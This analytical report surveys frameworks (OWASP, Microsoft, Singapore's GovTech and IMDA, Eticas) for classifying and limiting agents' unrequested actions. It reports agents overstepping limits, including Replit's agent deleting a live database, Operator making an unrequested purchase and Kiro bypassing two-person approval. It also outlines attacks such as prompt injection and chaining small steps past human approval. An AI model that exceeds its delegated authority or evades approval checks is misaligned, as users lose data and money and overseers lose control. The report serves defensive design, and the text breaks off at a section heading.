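Security specialists assume that the model will sometimes go wrong, so they focus on what it could access when it does. Their main remedy is least privilege, an old rule of computer security under which each part of a system gets only the access its job requires. For example, a deployer cannot foresee every reason an agent might buy a plane ticket, but it can decide whether the agent has a payment card.

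### OWASP's definition and its three root causes

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as a vulnerability that allows damaging actions when a large language model (LLM) produces unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". Common triggers include a weak model, a badly worded but harmless prompt, and prompt injection. The entry therefore covers both an agent that deletes a backup because it guessed wrong and one that does so on an attacker's instructions.

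OWASP classifies excessive agency as a vulnerability, a condition of the system that exists before anything goes wrong. An agent that can delete files it has no need to delete has excessive agency from launch, even if it never deletes one. Deletion is one possible effect of that condition. Qu and colleagues' definition of overeager operations, by contrast, covers only what the agent actually did. OWASP's approach suits engineers, who can find the problem by reading a configuration file, better than it suits someone who has to record an incident.

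OWASP traces the vulnerability to one or more of three root causes:

- **Excessive functionality** means that a tool does more than the job needs. A developer wants an agent to read documents, for example, but the ready-made tool can also change and delete them.
- **Excessive permissions** means that the systems behind the tool allow more than the job needs. A tool meant only to read a database might log in with an account that can also add, change and delete records.
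- **Excessive autonomy** means that nothing outside the model checks a high-impact action. In OWASP's example, a tool deletes a user's documents without asking for confirmation.

Engineers limit an agent's functionality in its tools and its permissions in the systems those tools connect to. For example, they can remove the delete function from a database tool. If they instead remove the database account's right to delete, the database rejects a delete command even if a tool sends it.

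OWASP gives the example of an assistant that summarises incoming email but can also send it. A tool that only reads mail would remove the excess functionality, a read-only login would remove the excess permission, and requiring the user to press "send" would remove the excess autonomy. The example concerns an attack, but the first two measures would also stop the agent from sending a message by mistake, and the third would give the user a chance to catch the mistake.

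OWASP also recommends that the system holding the data check every request against a policy, instead of relying on the model to restrict its own actions. It further recommends that agents act with the permissions of the user they serve, so that a mistake cannot affect other people's files. This second control protects colleagues better than it protects the user, because the user had permission to delete the backup that the agent deleted.

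OWASP lists logging and rate limits separately, as measures that reduce damage but don't prevent it. A cap on actions per minute gives someone time to notice an agent archiving an entire mailbox, but it doesn't stop a single command that deletes the only copy of a file.

### The rise from eighth place to third

The list has included this idea since it began. In a draft from July 2023, OWASP (2023) warned that unrestricted agency could lead to undesirable actions and that "LLMs should not self-police". It argued that controls belonged in the interfaces through which a model reaches other software. The finished 2023 list ranked excessive agency eighth.

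OWASP barely changed the definition for the 2025 edition, but it did change one control. *LLM08*, the 2023 entry, advised developers to have a person approve all actions, while the 2025 entry recommends approval only for high-impact ones. The newer rule is less burdensome, and it is consistent with Anthropic's finding that people catch fewer dangerous commands as the number of approval prompts grows.

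The 2026 edition, published in August, moved excessive agency from sixth place to third. OWASP's announcement (2026) confirms the new rank only in a supporter's statement, in which Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls the category "now number three". Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports the same move and gives a definition that matches the 2025 wording.

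This was also the first edition to use incident data. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company that interviewed the project's leaders, OWASP collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and 6,639 of them had enough detail to sort. The incidents counted for a quarter of each ranking and a vote among practitioners for the rest. Voters put prompt injection first, but on incidents alone it would have dropped out of the top ten. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security company Invicti, says the votes and the incidents both supported ranking excessive agency higher.

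The agreement is good evidence that agents with too much access now cause real damage. It is little help in judging how much of that damage was accidental, because a category that ignores cause cannot separate accidents from attacks. The records probably also overrepresent attacks, since vulnerability databases mainly collect software flaws, and a case where an agent works as designed but deletes the wrong file would not normally be recorded. Part of the rise must also come from changes in what companies deploy. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most applications were chat interfaces or single-step tools when the list began, but agents had become the norm by 2026.

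Some unrequested actions may have been classified as misinformation instead. OWASP now defines misinformation as false or misleading output that appears credible enough to influence a person, an automated process or an agent's action. Respan (2026), a company that sells tools for testing agents, describes how a fluent wrong answer can become a wrong action several steps later. An agent that wrongly concludes a backup is junk and then deletes it fits misinformation and excessive agency equally well. Practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom of the list, but it ranked near the top in the incident data, the widest disagreement for any category.

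### A separate list for agents

In December 2025 OWASP published a second list, which covers agents. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario explain in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that the project had already addressed excessive agency but needed to cover agent security in more depth. The 2026 edition of the older list then distinguished the scope of the two lists. Invicti reports that the older list covers models used as components of an application, while the newer one covers models that act, with tools, memory and downstream consequences.

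Most harmful actions that nobody requested fall within the scope of the newer list, but excessive agency remains on the older one, with a cross-reference. The newer list has no entry by that name. Instead, several of its entries each cover part of the topic.

One entry, tool misuse, covers agents that turn legitimate tools to destructive ends. Another, identity and privilege abuse, covers credentials that let an agent operate far beyond its intended scope. Separating the two is useful because it leaves room for an agent that had the right tools and used them badly. The agent that deleted a backup while tidying a folder fits better under tool misuse than under any heading about excess. However, Sotiropoulos and colleagues illustrate tool misuse with a case involving Amazon Q, a coding assistant, in which an attacker had planted the destructive instructions.

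In 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database. Sotiropoulos and colleagues call this the "Replit meltdown" and list it under rogue agents, an entry they associate with misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* describes the entry more broadly, as agents "drifting or being compromised" so that they cause harm beyond their intended scope.

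The broader wording of "rogue agents" applies regardless of cause, much as "excessive agency" does. The narrower wording requires an investigator to judge what the agent was trying to do, even though the security list was meant to avoid asking why an agent acted. The Replit agent also used a legitimate tool destructively, so "tool misuse" would have described the deletion without requiring a judgment about the agent's motives.

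Sotiropoulos and colleagues' category of human-agent trust exploitation includes cases where an agent's confident, polished explanation led people to approve harmful actions. Requiring user confirmation is therefore a limited remedy for excessive autonomy, because it depends on how well the action is described to the user.

### Microsoft's grid

Microsoft's April 2025 white paper, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, lists excessive agency as one of many failure modes. The company's AI Red Team started with failures it had found in Microsoft's own agents. Staff who research, secure and build such systems then vetted the list, and the team refined it through interviews with outside practitioners. Microsoft later described this first version as largely forward-looking, so its scenarios are best read as examples of what could happen.

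Microsoft's taxonomy classifies failures as security or safety failures, and as novel or existing. Security failures cause a loss of confidentiality, availability or integrity in the agentic system, meaning that someone sees what they should not, the system stops working, or someone alters it. Safety failures affect the responsible use of AI and often harm users or society. Novel failures are unique to agents, while existing failures have appeared in other AI systems but are more likely or more serious in agents.

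Three of the scenarios involve a drastic action that nobody requested. In one, an agent that has to add new entries to a database deletes old ones to make room. In another, a user tells an agent to "get rid of it" and the agent removes a whole table. In the last, an agent working in human resources dismisses an employee. Microsoft puts them in three different cells:

| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
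| **Novel** | Prioritisation: the agent deletes database entries to make room | Attacks such as the compromise or impersonation of an agent |
| **Existing** | Misinterpretation: "get rid of it" removes a table | Excessive agency: the agent dismisses an employee |

Misinterpretation counts as an existing failure because chatbots misread instructions long before agents existed. Prioritisation counts as novel because only a system that pursues objectives by taking actions can sacrifice old records to meet an objective. Excessive agency falls under security, presumably because it concerns how much power the organisation gave the agent.

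Both database scenarios nevertheless end with records missing, but what happened inside the model differs. One agent prioritized new entries over old ones, while the other misunderstood what "it" referred to. A log would contain a delete command in both cases, and the model's written reasoning may not be enough to tell which of these happened.

All three scenarios would also count as excessive agency under OWASP's definition, since each agent had the power to do something drastic and acted without confirmation. The term therefore covers much less in Microsoft's taxonomy than in OWASP's list. Anyone who compares figures for "excessive agency" from two organisations needs to know which document each followed.

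The overlap does little harm when engineers use the taxonomy to think through a design, as Microsoft recommends. A team that works down the list will consider an unwanted deletion two or three times and may come up with a different safeguard each time: clearer instructions to prevent misreading, a rule against destroying existing data to meet a target, or narrower permissions. The overlap causes more trouble after an incident, because whoever files the report has to guess the cause, and that guess determines whether the loss counts as a safety or a security failure.

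### What the 2026 revision means for accidents

Microsoft published a second version in June 2026, and its *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* gives four reasons. Open-source agent software had spread faster than security staff were ready for, and connections between models and outside tools had accumulated known flaws. Agents that operate a computer's graphical interface had moved from research into products. The red team had also spent a year attacking deployed agents, which confirmed some of its predictions and disproved others.

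None of the seven failure modes that Microsoft added describes an agent that goes wrong by itself. Six are forms of attack:

- compromise of the components and tools that an agent draws on;
- redirection of its goal;
- false claims of authority between agents;
- deception through what an agent sees on a screen;
- contamination of a working session;
- abuse of the protocols that connect agents to tools.

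The remaining addition covers an agent that reveals details of its own construction, which matters mainly because attackers can use them.

The revision adds to the earlier entries, so accidents remain in the taxonomy, but they may still get less attention from red teams. Microsoft says the seven additions should be mandatory areas for red teams, and a team with limited time is likely to take that time from something else. The evidence is also skewed toward attacks, because red teamers play the part of an attacker. A year of their work will turn up many attacks and few deletions that follow from an ordinary request to tidy up. Tests like those by Qu and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues are better suited to finding such deletions.

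Some of the new advice would nonetheless help with accidents. Microsoft found that getting past human approval was the failure its red teams exploited most consistently. One method was to chain together small steps that didn't clearly need review individually, although their combined result did. Scope creep can produce the same kind of chain without an attacker.

Microsoft recommends splitting a compound action into its parts before asking for approval, and basing the level of approval partly on how reversible the action is. It also recommends that the software write the approval request from the actual tool calls, not from the agent's description of them. A user who sees that "tidy the folder" includes deleting a file of passwords has a better chance of objecting, whether the deletion stems from an attack or from the agent's bad guess.

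### The case for ignoring the cause

A single restriction on access can prevent harm from many causes. A filter for hostile text would not prevent the oversteps that Zhang and colleagues found under ordinary pressures, but an account without permission to delete protects the data from deletion in both cases. Engineers can set this restriction without predicting what the model will misinterpret, and investigators do not need to establish its reasoning.

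Access restrictions are also more certain than training. A model that can't access a record can't delete it, whereas better training only makes a mistaken deletion less likely. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login and identity software, told ReversingLabs that permissions can be deterministic even when the model is probabilistic.

The 2026 list rests on the same reasoning. As Invicti quotes it, developers should "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. This wording implies that someone is deceiving the model. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, puts it more broadly in OWASP's announcement, where he assumes that AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled". The argument is at least as strong when the model fails without being deceived.

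Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, rejects part of this view. He told ReversingLabs that a system needs agency to find and repair its own weaknesses, so restricting that agency may leave an organisation less secure. He also argues that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance when the agent generates new behaviour on every run. He would focus instead on detecting failures quickly and letting the system adapt.

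His point about approval is fair, but least privilege does not depend on predicting behaviour. A read-only account blocks every deletion, including ones nobody imagined. Learning from failures also requires that the losses be tolerable, which is a reasonable assumption for archived email but much less so for the only copy of a file.

### Harm within correct permissions

The access view has more difficulty with an agent that needed every permission it had. An agent needs permission to delete files to clear junk from a folder. In the test by Qu and colleagues, the junk and the backup were in the same folder, so permission to delete there covered both. Only a file-by-file list could have separated them, and a user who had written one would have had little need for the agent.

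The difficulty is that OWASP measures excess against the system's intended operation, which the deployer decides before anyone uses it, while the user's request is usually narrower and changes from task to task. For an assistant that only summarises email, the two are nearly the same, and least privilege works very well. But a coding agent's intended operation includes almost anything a programmer might do. OWASP advises against open-ended tools such as a general command line, but access to a command line is much of what makes coding agents useful.

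Better tools can limit the harm an agent does while still letting it do its task. If the deployer replaces the delete function with one that moves files to a recoverable folder, the agent can tidy up without destroying the backup. A spending limit similarly reduces the harm from unwanted purchases. There is no obvious equivalent for an email to the wrong person, which the recipient may read within seconds.

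When an agent has the right permissions and still causes harm, only OWASP's third root cause, excessive autonomy, can explain it. This preserves the definition but makes it less useful, because a critic can say after any damaging action that the agent should have asked first, and every accident would then count as excessive autonomy. The label helps an engineer only if the deployer could have known beforehand that the particular action needed approval. Deleting a production database clearly needs approval, but deleting an old file with an uninformative name may not seem to, even when the file holds the only passwords to a live system.

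The 2026 edition partly addresses this. According to Respan, it recommends sending privileged commands through a policy engine, a program that applies fixed rules and checks both the details of a command and the intent behind it at the moment of execution. Fixed rules can handle the details, such as whether a file is in a permitted folder or a payment exceeds a limit. But the user expressed the intent in a sentence like "tidy this folder", which a person or another model has to interpret and can misread.

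## The view that risk follows from what the agent is able to do

Under a capability-based framework, an organisation lists everything the agent can do and attaches risks to each capability, whether or not the agent needs it. The list therefore includes dangerous capabilities that the agent's job requires, which least privilege does not remove.

The most detailed example is GovTech Singapore's Agentic Risk and Capability Framework. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) introduces the framework, which is designed for organisations that run too many agents to keep assessing each one in depth. In the framework, a "capability" is an action that an agent can carry out by itself with the tools and resources it has, such as making a payment, so a careless agent that can make payments has the same capability as a reliable one.

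### From a capability to a control

An organisation first describes the agent's components (the model, tools, instructions and memory), its design and its capabilities. The design covers how several agents work together, what each can access, and how people monitor them. Every agent has components and a design, so every agent has at least the risks attached to those.

The framework lists 13 capabilities, and agents differ in which ones they have. Cognitive capabilities include planning and delegating work to other agents. Interaction capabilities include business transactions, official communication, and control of a computer's mouse and keyboard. Operational capabilities are running code, managing files and data, and managing systems.

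Khoo and colleagues prefer to analyze capabilities rather than tools because several search tools do the same job, while a single connection to the code-hosting service GitHub allows many different actions. Rules written for each tool would soon be out of date. The researchers also expect people without technical training to find a list of actions easier to understand.

Each risk in the register combines one of these elements with a type of failure (the agent itself fails, an attacker manipulates it, or a tool malfunctions) and a resulting harm. For example, combining file and data management with agent failure and damage to data gives the risk of unintended deletion. Some combinations make no sense, so Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks that research or industry cases support. Their draft register contains 46 risks. Each has controls at up to three levels: fundamental requirements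 (Level 0), controls that organisations should adopt or adapt (Level 1), and best practices for high-risk systems (Level 2).

Unrequested deletion has its own entry, which covers an agent that changes or deletes data "without explicit user instruction or authorisation". The Level 0 control is to keep old versions or make deletions recoverable. Withholding write access unless it is strictly necessary and requiring approval for destructive changes are both Level 1. Putting recovery first makes sense because it works even when a user approves a deletion without reading the request. However, the recovery control applies to managed storage services, so it would not protect a folder on someone's laptop.

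The entry for purchases instead covers transactions outside the organisation's approval thresholds, roles or limits, and does not mention what the user wanted. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy baking supplies and it buys a plane ticket that costs less than the spending limit. The purchase is within the agent's authority, so it would have to be recorded in the register as a plan that fails to meet the user's requirements. The recommended controls would still help, since they include asking the user to confirm every transaction and limiting the agent to proposing purchases that a separate program carries out.

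The assessment also depends on a complete inventory of the agent's capabilities. An agent that controls a mouse and keyboard can empty a folder or buy a ticket, but Khoo and colleagues list only hidden instructions and exposure of sensitive data as risks of computer use. The assessment covers deletions and purchases only if the organisation also lists file management and business transactions. The inventory can go out of date. If a research agent later gains permission to save its reports in a shared folder, it can overwrite other files there, and the original assessment will not include that risk.

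The strongest reason to use this approach is that it works before anything goes wrong. A developer who plans to let an agent manage files can look up the deletion risk and its controls before writing any code, without having to decide whether the agent's access is excessive. A central team can also use the same form for every agent, with lighter requirements for agents that can do less.

### What the scores rest on

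The organisation next scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood. Impact depends on matters such as the sensitivity of the data and how critical the system is. Likelihood depends mainly on how easily the failure could occur. The organisation also sets a minimum for each score. If *I* and *L* are the scores for impact and likelihood, and *t* is the minimum for each, a risk is relevant and requires explicit mitigation when

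*I* ≥ *t*<sub>I</sub> and *L* ≥ *t*<sub>L</sub>.

Khoo and colleagues apply this to Vibe Coder, an imaginary agent that builds simple web applications for people who cannot program. They give the deletion of database tables or files an impact of 3 because the applications are deployed only to a test environment. They give it a likelihood of 4 because Replit's coding agent had already failed this way. Both scores meet the minimum of 3, so the risk is relevant. An agent working on a live database would presumably get a higher impact score for the same deletion.

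Separate minimums for impact and likelihood can produce odd results. If the minimums are 3 and 4 respectively, a risk scored 3 and 4 requires mitigation, but one scored 5 and 3 does not, even though its scores have a higher product (15 against 12). Mitigation could therefore not be required for a rare but catastrophic deletion. An organisation could avoid this by making an exception for risks with the highest impact.

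Those are the minimums in the other worked example, an imaginary research agent that plans a search, reads web pages and writes a report. It has no file-management capability, so unrequested deletion never enters its assessment. Three of the risks that do enter are:

| Risk | Impact | Likelihood | Reason given for the likelihood | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans that fail to meet the user's requirements | 3 | 2 | Generally rare unless the topic is highly specialised | No |
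| Missing decision records, which prevent an audit of failures | 2 | 2 | Possible in theory, but no demonstrated failures so far | No |
| Controversial or sensitive content | 3 | 4 | Not systematically demonstrated in academic papers, but relatively easy to produce | Yes |

The risk of unsuitable plans is the closest of the three to an unrequested action. Khoo and colleagues score it as unlikely except on highly specialised topics. But when they score the risk of invented facts, they say users are likely to ask about such topics. If so, the likelihood score for unsuitable plans should be higher, and a score of 4 would make the risk relevant.

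In the other two rows, the assessor uses the absence of demonstrated failures to support a 2 for missing records, but gives sensitive content a 4 although no paper has demonstrated it systematically. The higher score is defensible because an agent could obviously produce such content easily, but the difference shows that the assessor is using their own judgement to decide what a lack of evidence means. It is also awkward to score missing records by demonstrated failures, since failures are harder to demonstrate without records.

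The same problem affects unrequested actions. Older tests often did not record them, so an assessor looking for demonstrated failures could have found few and given a low score. The score of 4 for Vibe Coder is based on one publicised case, which Khoo and colleagues describe as relatively rare and not easily reproduced. Before that case became public, an assessor using the same reasoning would have had less reason to give a 4, even though the agents were no safer. Benchmarks such as the one by Qu and colleagues provide a better starting point, although an assessor would have to adjust the rates they report for ordinary use.

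Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet evaluated the framework empirically. It would be particularly useful to test whether separate teams give the same agent similar scores, and whether organisations that follow the scores have fewer incidents.

### Singapore's advice on setting limits

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is broader guidance for organisations that deploy agents. Its description of the parts of an agent draws on GovTech's work. IMDA published the framework in January and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

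IMDA lists five harmful outcomes:

- erroneous actions, such as booking an appointment on the wrong date;
- unauthorised actions, which fall outside the agent's permitted scope or authority;
- biased or unfair actions, for example in hiring or the award of grants;
- data breaches, which include wrongly changing sensitive data as well as exposing it;
- disruption to connected systems, such as deleting the code of a live product.

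The revision gives more weight to what the user wanted. In the January version, IMDA's example of an unauthorised action was an agent skipping an approval required by company policy or a standard procedure. The May version adds approvals required by "explicit human instruction". It also warns that an agent may misinterpret the user's intent and make a plan that contradicts it. If a user asks an agent to check before deleting anything and it doesn't, the deletion now clearly counts as unauthorised, even if the company has no rule about deletions.

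IMDA recommends assessing an agent on factors that affect impact, such as whether it can change data or only read it, and factors that affect likelihood, such as its autonomy and the complexity of its task. The May revision adds the complexity of the whole system and the use of agents from outside suppliers, which an organisation may be less able to observe and control.

IMDA then advises organisations to apply least privilege to the agent's tools and data, and to make the agent follow a set procedure for routine processes instead of planning every step itself. Access limits cannot stop an agent with permission to delete from deciding on a deletion by itself, but a set procedure gives it less opportunity to do so. IMDA also advises organisations to contain the damage from a malfunction, for instance by running risky code in an isolated environment and preparing a way to take the agent offline.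 It notes that conventional rule-based software suits some jobs better than an agent.

Where possible, IMDA prefers software-enforced limits to instructions given to the model. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA explains that an agent may bypass or "forget" an approval rule written in its prompt. It also recommends using several agents with narrow roles rather than a single agent with unrestricted access.

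A case study in the framework shows how a company can turn such advice into rules for individual actions. Dayos, which sells business automation software, scored each type of internal IT request by how severe a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent does not work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes and releases of live software.

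This is more precise than one score for the whole agent, because the same agent can reset a password freely but is not allowed to change a security setting. But the agent also judges each request's urgency and complexity, so if it misreads a request, the request could be handled the wrong way. Dayos also classes access requests as fully reversible. An engineer can withdraw access granted by mistake, but cannot undo the disclosure if someone has already read a confidential file. The case study reports annual savings of $121,000 in licence costs but gives no error rate.

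### Agents as a category of their own

A general risk register may have no obvious place for what an agent does. More than 45 researchers and practitioners met at the 2024 Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety to discuss gaps of this kind. The proceedings, *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), list expanded taxonomies of harm and rigorous safeguards for agents among five research priorities. They define a hazard as a source of possible harm, whereas Khoo and colleagues use the word for the resulting impact, so anyone combining the two works would need to translate the term.

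*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) describes IBM's AI Risk Atlas as organised by stage, with groups for input, inference and output as well as non-technical and agentic risks. A machine-readable copy of an earlier taxonomy from Eticas, a company that audits AI systems, labels IBM's agentic group "new and amplified risks" and associates it with explainability, robustness and computational inefficiency. Of these, robustness seems the most natural place for an unrequested deletion.

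Eticas's own taxonomy makes agentic AI one of ten main categories. Galdon Clavell and colleagues give the example of an agent with deletion access that over-interprets an instruction, much like the case of the agent that deleted a backup while tidying. The earlier copy lists "unnecessary or out-of-scope actions" separately from excessive permissions, so an auditor can record an overstep without showing that the agent had too much access.

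Galdon Clavell and colleagues compared their categories with 18 other frameworks and found close matches for agentic AI in only five. The European Union's AI Act and the risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST had weaker matches, and the other 11 had none. Bias, by contrast, had close matches in at least ten. The researchers say agentic AI has so few matches because the binding rules were finalised before agents came into wide use, or just as they did.

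The gap is probably real, but a law may still cover agents even where no match was found. Eticas staff made the comparisons by hand, and a general duty to make a high-risk system accurate and robust could apply to a system that deletes the wrong records. However, an auditor has no specific heading under which to test for that failure.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues also partly address the problem of subjective scores by deriving severity from test results. Their worked example uses published results on whether an older model, GPT-4-0314, would reveal an email address that appeared earlier in its input. The model revealed the address in 0% of trials with no example of such a disclosure, 51% after one example and 84% after three. They convert those rates to severities of 1, 4 and 5 on a scale from 0 to 5, and base the grade on the worst result because an average would hide how quickly the protection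 failed.

The same conversion would need different thresholds for unrequested actions. The top severity starts at 60% for this kind of leak and at 30% for personal data that a model memorised in training. The highest overstep rate that Qu and colleagues found, 27.7%, would fall below both. Yet few people would trust their files to an agent that oversteps in more than a quarter of its runs. Someone would have to judge what rate of unwanted deletions is tolerable. So far, Eticas has run the whole procedure, from test to grade, only on privacy and on bias and fairness.

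## How to tell that an agent has gone beyond its task

People have to establish what an agent was supposed to do before they can count its unwanted actions or decide what rate of them is tolerable. The frameworks and tests use four baselines: the literal instruction, the user's intention, the permissions granted, and the authority delegated. An action that counts as scope creep under one baseline may be proper under another.

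### Four baselines for one inbox

Suppose a consultant gives an agent full access to her email account and types "tidy my inbox". The agent archives old newsletters. It also unsubscribes her from a dozen mailing lists, deletes several threads that look finished, and declines a client's invitation she has left unanswered for a week.

The literal instruction covers whatever her words describe. It includes deleting threads, because that makes an inbox tidier. Unsubscribing and sending the reply are not tidying in the ordinary sense, because unsubscribing changes what will arrive next month and the reply puts a message in someone else's inbox. Anyone can check the wording afterwards, but it is a poor guide to harm. It permits the deletion, which may do the most damage, and excludes the unsubscribing, which she may be glad of.

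Her intention is what she actually wanted. She might welcome an end to the shop newsletters but not to those of her professional association, and she might need one of the deleted threads because it records an agreed fee. This baseline is closest to the definition of an unrequested action, which depends on what the user would have approved. But the agent has to guess her intention, and an investigator has to rely on her account of it. She may also have had no opinion about some of the mailing lists until their emails stopped arriving.

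One baseline is the agent's permissions, meaning what the software lets it do. The user's account lets the agent archive, delete and send emails and unsubscribe from mailing lists, so by this baseline it has done nothing wrong. An engineer can confirm that from the account settings without asking the user. But the settings would be the same if she had asked the agent only to find one message, so they don't show whether it went beyond her request.

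An agent's delegated authority is what its user has entitled it to do on their behalf. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) takes this idea from agency law, which governs people who act for others, such as lawyers and company directors. He uses the law as a way to think about the problem, and acknowledges that US common law does not currently recognise a computer program as a legal agent.

Kolt relies mainly on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an authoritative summary of agency law. Under the Restatement, an agent must follow lawful instructions and stay within the authority given by the principal (the person it acts for). That authority extends to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Where the instructions leave gaps, the agent must reasonably infer what the principal wants from her words, her conduct and the situation, and in some circumstances it must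 ask her.

Archiving newsletters and deleting obvious junk are plainly part of tidying an inbox. If the consultant has ignored a shop's emails for a year, the agent can reasonably infer that she does not want them, although it may need to ask before cancelling a dozen subscriptions. It cannot infer from an unanswered invitation that she wants to decline.

| Action | Literal instruction | User's intention | Permissions granted | Authority delegated |
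|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archives old newsletters | Within | Within | Within | Within |
| Unsubscribes from mailing lists | Beyond | Within for shops, beyond for her professional association | Within | Uncertain, so the agent should ask |
| Deletes threads that look finished | Within | Beyond if she needed the record | Within | Within for junk, beyond for correspondence with clients |
| Declines a client's invitation | Beyond | Beyond | Within | Beyond |

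Authority differs from intention because it depends on what the user conveyed, not on what she privately wanted. Suppose she asks an agent to cancel the newsletters she never opens, and it cancels one she loves but never opens. The agent has disappointed her without exceeding its authority. Authority also differs from permission. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Tamar Frankel, who observed that people could use delegated power for more purposes than they may. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) draws much the same distinction for software, separating what an agent is able and permitted to do from the authority that current evidence justifies.

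Authority is hard to judge because it depends on what is "reasonable". In Kolt's example, a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting with $100,000. The instruction leaves open which platform to use, which customers to target and how to market to them, so almost any sale could count as incidental to the goal. Kolt suggests adding a duty of loyalty to the user, and training agents to be uncertain about what their users want so that they ask more often. The duty of loyalty works best against an agent that exploits a gap in its instructions to benefit someone else, and is less useful when an agent deletes a thread that it has simply misjudged.

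None of the four baselines automatically protects the client whose invitation the agent declined. Kolt argues that agents should serve more than their users' interests, because agents' actions affect other people. An agent that invented an excuse for the consultant's absence would have wronged the client even if the consultant had approved the reply.

### Which baseline each framework assumes

OpenAI's 2023 white paper comes closest to judging an agent's actions by what the user intended. It starts from the goals the user specifies and relies on default behaviours to fill in what the user left unsaid. The company's later *Model Spec* puts more weight on what the agent is authorised to do, since its "scope of autonomy" is an understanding between user and agent about which side effects are acceptable.

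OWASP compares the agent's permissions with the deployer's purpose, not the user's request. If the deployer built the consultant's assistant to manage every aspect of her email, its access was not excessive, and OWASP could object only that nothing required the agent to check with her first. Microsoft's misinterpretation category depends instead on what the user meant.

The two Singapore frameworks each use more than one baseline. GovTech's risk register compares deletions with the user's instructions but purchases with the organisation's limits. IMDA uses permitted scope and authority and, since May 2026, also an approval that a person explicitly asked for.

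Google DeepMind's paper measures misalignment against the developer's intent. A developer normally intends its model to serve the user, so this often gives the same result as measuring against the user's intent, but the user's wishes count only indirectly. Chan and colleagues provide no such baseline, because a system's degree of agency does not establish what its task was.

These four baselines suit different purposes. Permissions are the most useful before an agent runs, when nobody knows what the user will ask for. Authority is the best for judging an action afterwards, since an investigator can reconstruct it from the request, earlier approvals and the circumstances. The investigator still needs to consider intention to establish whether the user lost something she cared about.

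### A single overreach and gradual widening

An agent can exceed its task in one step, or its remit can grow gradually until it covers things nobody would have agreed to at the start. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 publicly reported incidents, separates the two. A "boundary violation" happens in one step, when the agent reaches further or does more than the user understood they had delegated in the current task. "Overextension of delegated authority" happens gradually, as permissions or decisions delegated for one purpose extend into broader activities.

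Researchers found 261 boundary violations and 44 cases of overextension, and an incident could count as both. In one boundary violation, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 with his stored card. He had not asked for or authorized the purchase, but the agent's permissions allowed it.

The ratio is weak evidence of how common each kind is in practice. The incidents come from two public databases that depend largely on news coverage, and an unwanted purchase is more newsworthy than a permission that slowly became too broad. The study also defines agents loosely. It counts as a boundary violation a case in which an image generator lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot.

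The two kinds can also be hard to tell apart. Wang and colleagues use Amazon's coding agent Kiro as an example of overextension. Kiro was assigned to fix a bug. It inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The access had spread from one purpose to another, but the outage came from a single task.

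Gradual widening of an agent's scope usually happens through changes to its settings. The consultant might approve one deletion and tick "always allow" to stop the prompts. A month later, the same permission lets the agent delete a client's correspondence during an unrelated task. If the product then starts acting without confirmation by default, she will see even less of what it does. Checking the agent's actions against the permissions baseline cannot reveal this, because every change to the settings also changes the baseline. Someone has to compare the current permissions with the purpose for which she first granted them.

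Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Let the Agent Do It?* that people do relax in this way. They interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Two-thirds (67.3%) said they were less likely to grant a request that did not fit the task, so most do consider more than the type of access. But 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% approved requests by default. These last two figures are self-reported, so the real ones are probably higher.

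A long run of approvals may therefore reflect fatigue, and Salerno and colleagues advise developers not to treat it as evidence of a stable preference. An agent that learned from the consultant's clicks could conclude that she approves of deleting correspondence when she had just stopped reading the prompts.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) evaluated five commercial agents and found that the only alternative to repeated permission prompts was often an automated reviewer that users had little or no control over. It also warns that fatigue from these prompts makes people more likely to grant too many permissions.

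*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that users wrote in advance blocked less overreach than either having users approve each action or leaving the decision to an automated reviewer. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", which sent the decisions back to them during the day, and people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

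Another remedy is to make permissions expire. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that, for high-stakes tasks, an agent should receive access only when it needs it and only for the duration of the task. An agent that passes work to another agent should hand over only the access the smaller job requires. A permission granted last month would then no longer cover a deletion today. However, people would again face many of the permission prompts they were trying to avoid, unless the software can work out from the task which permissions to issue.

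### What the tests measure

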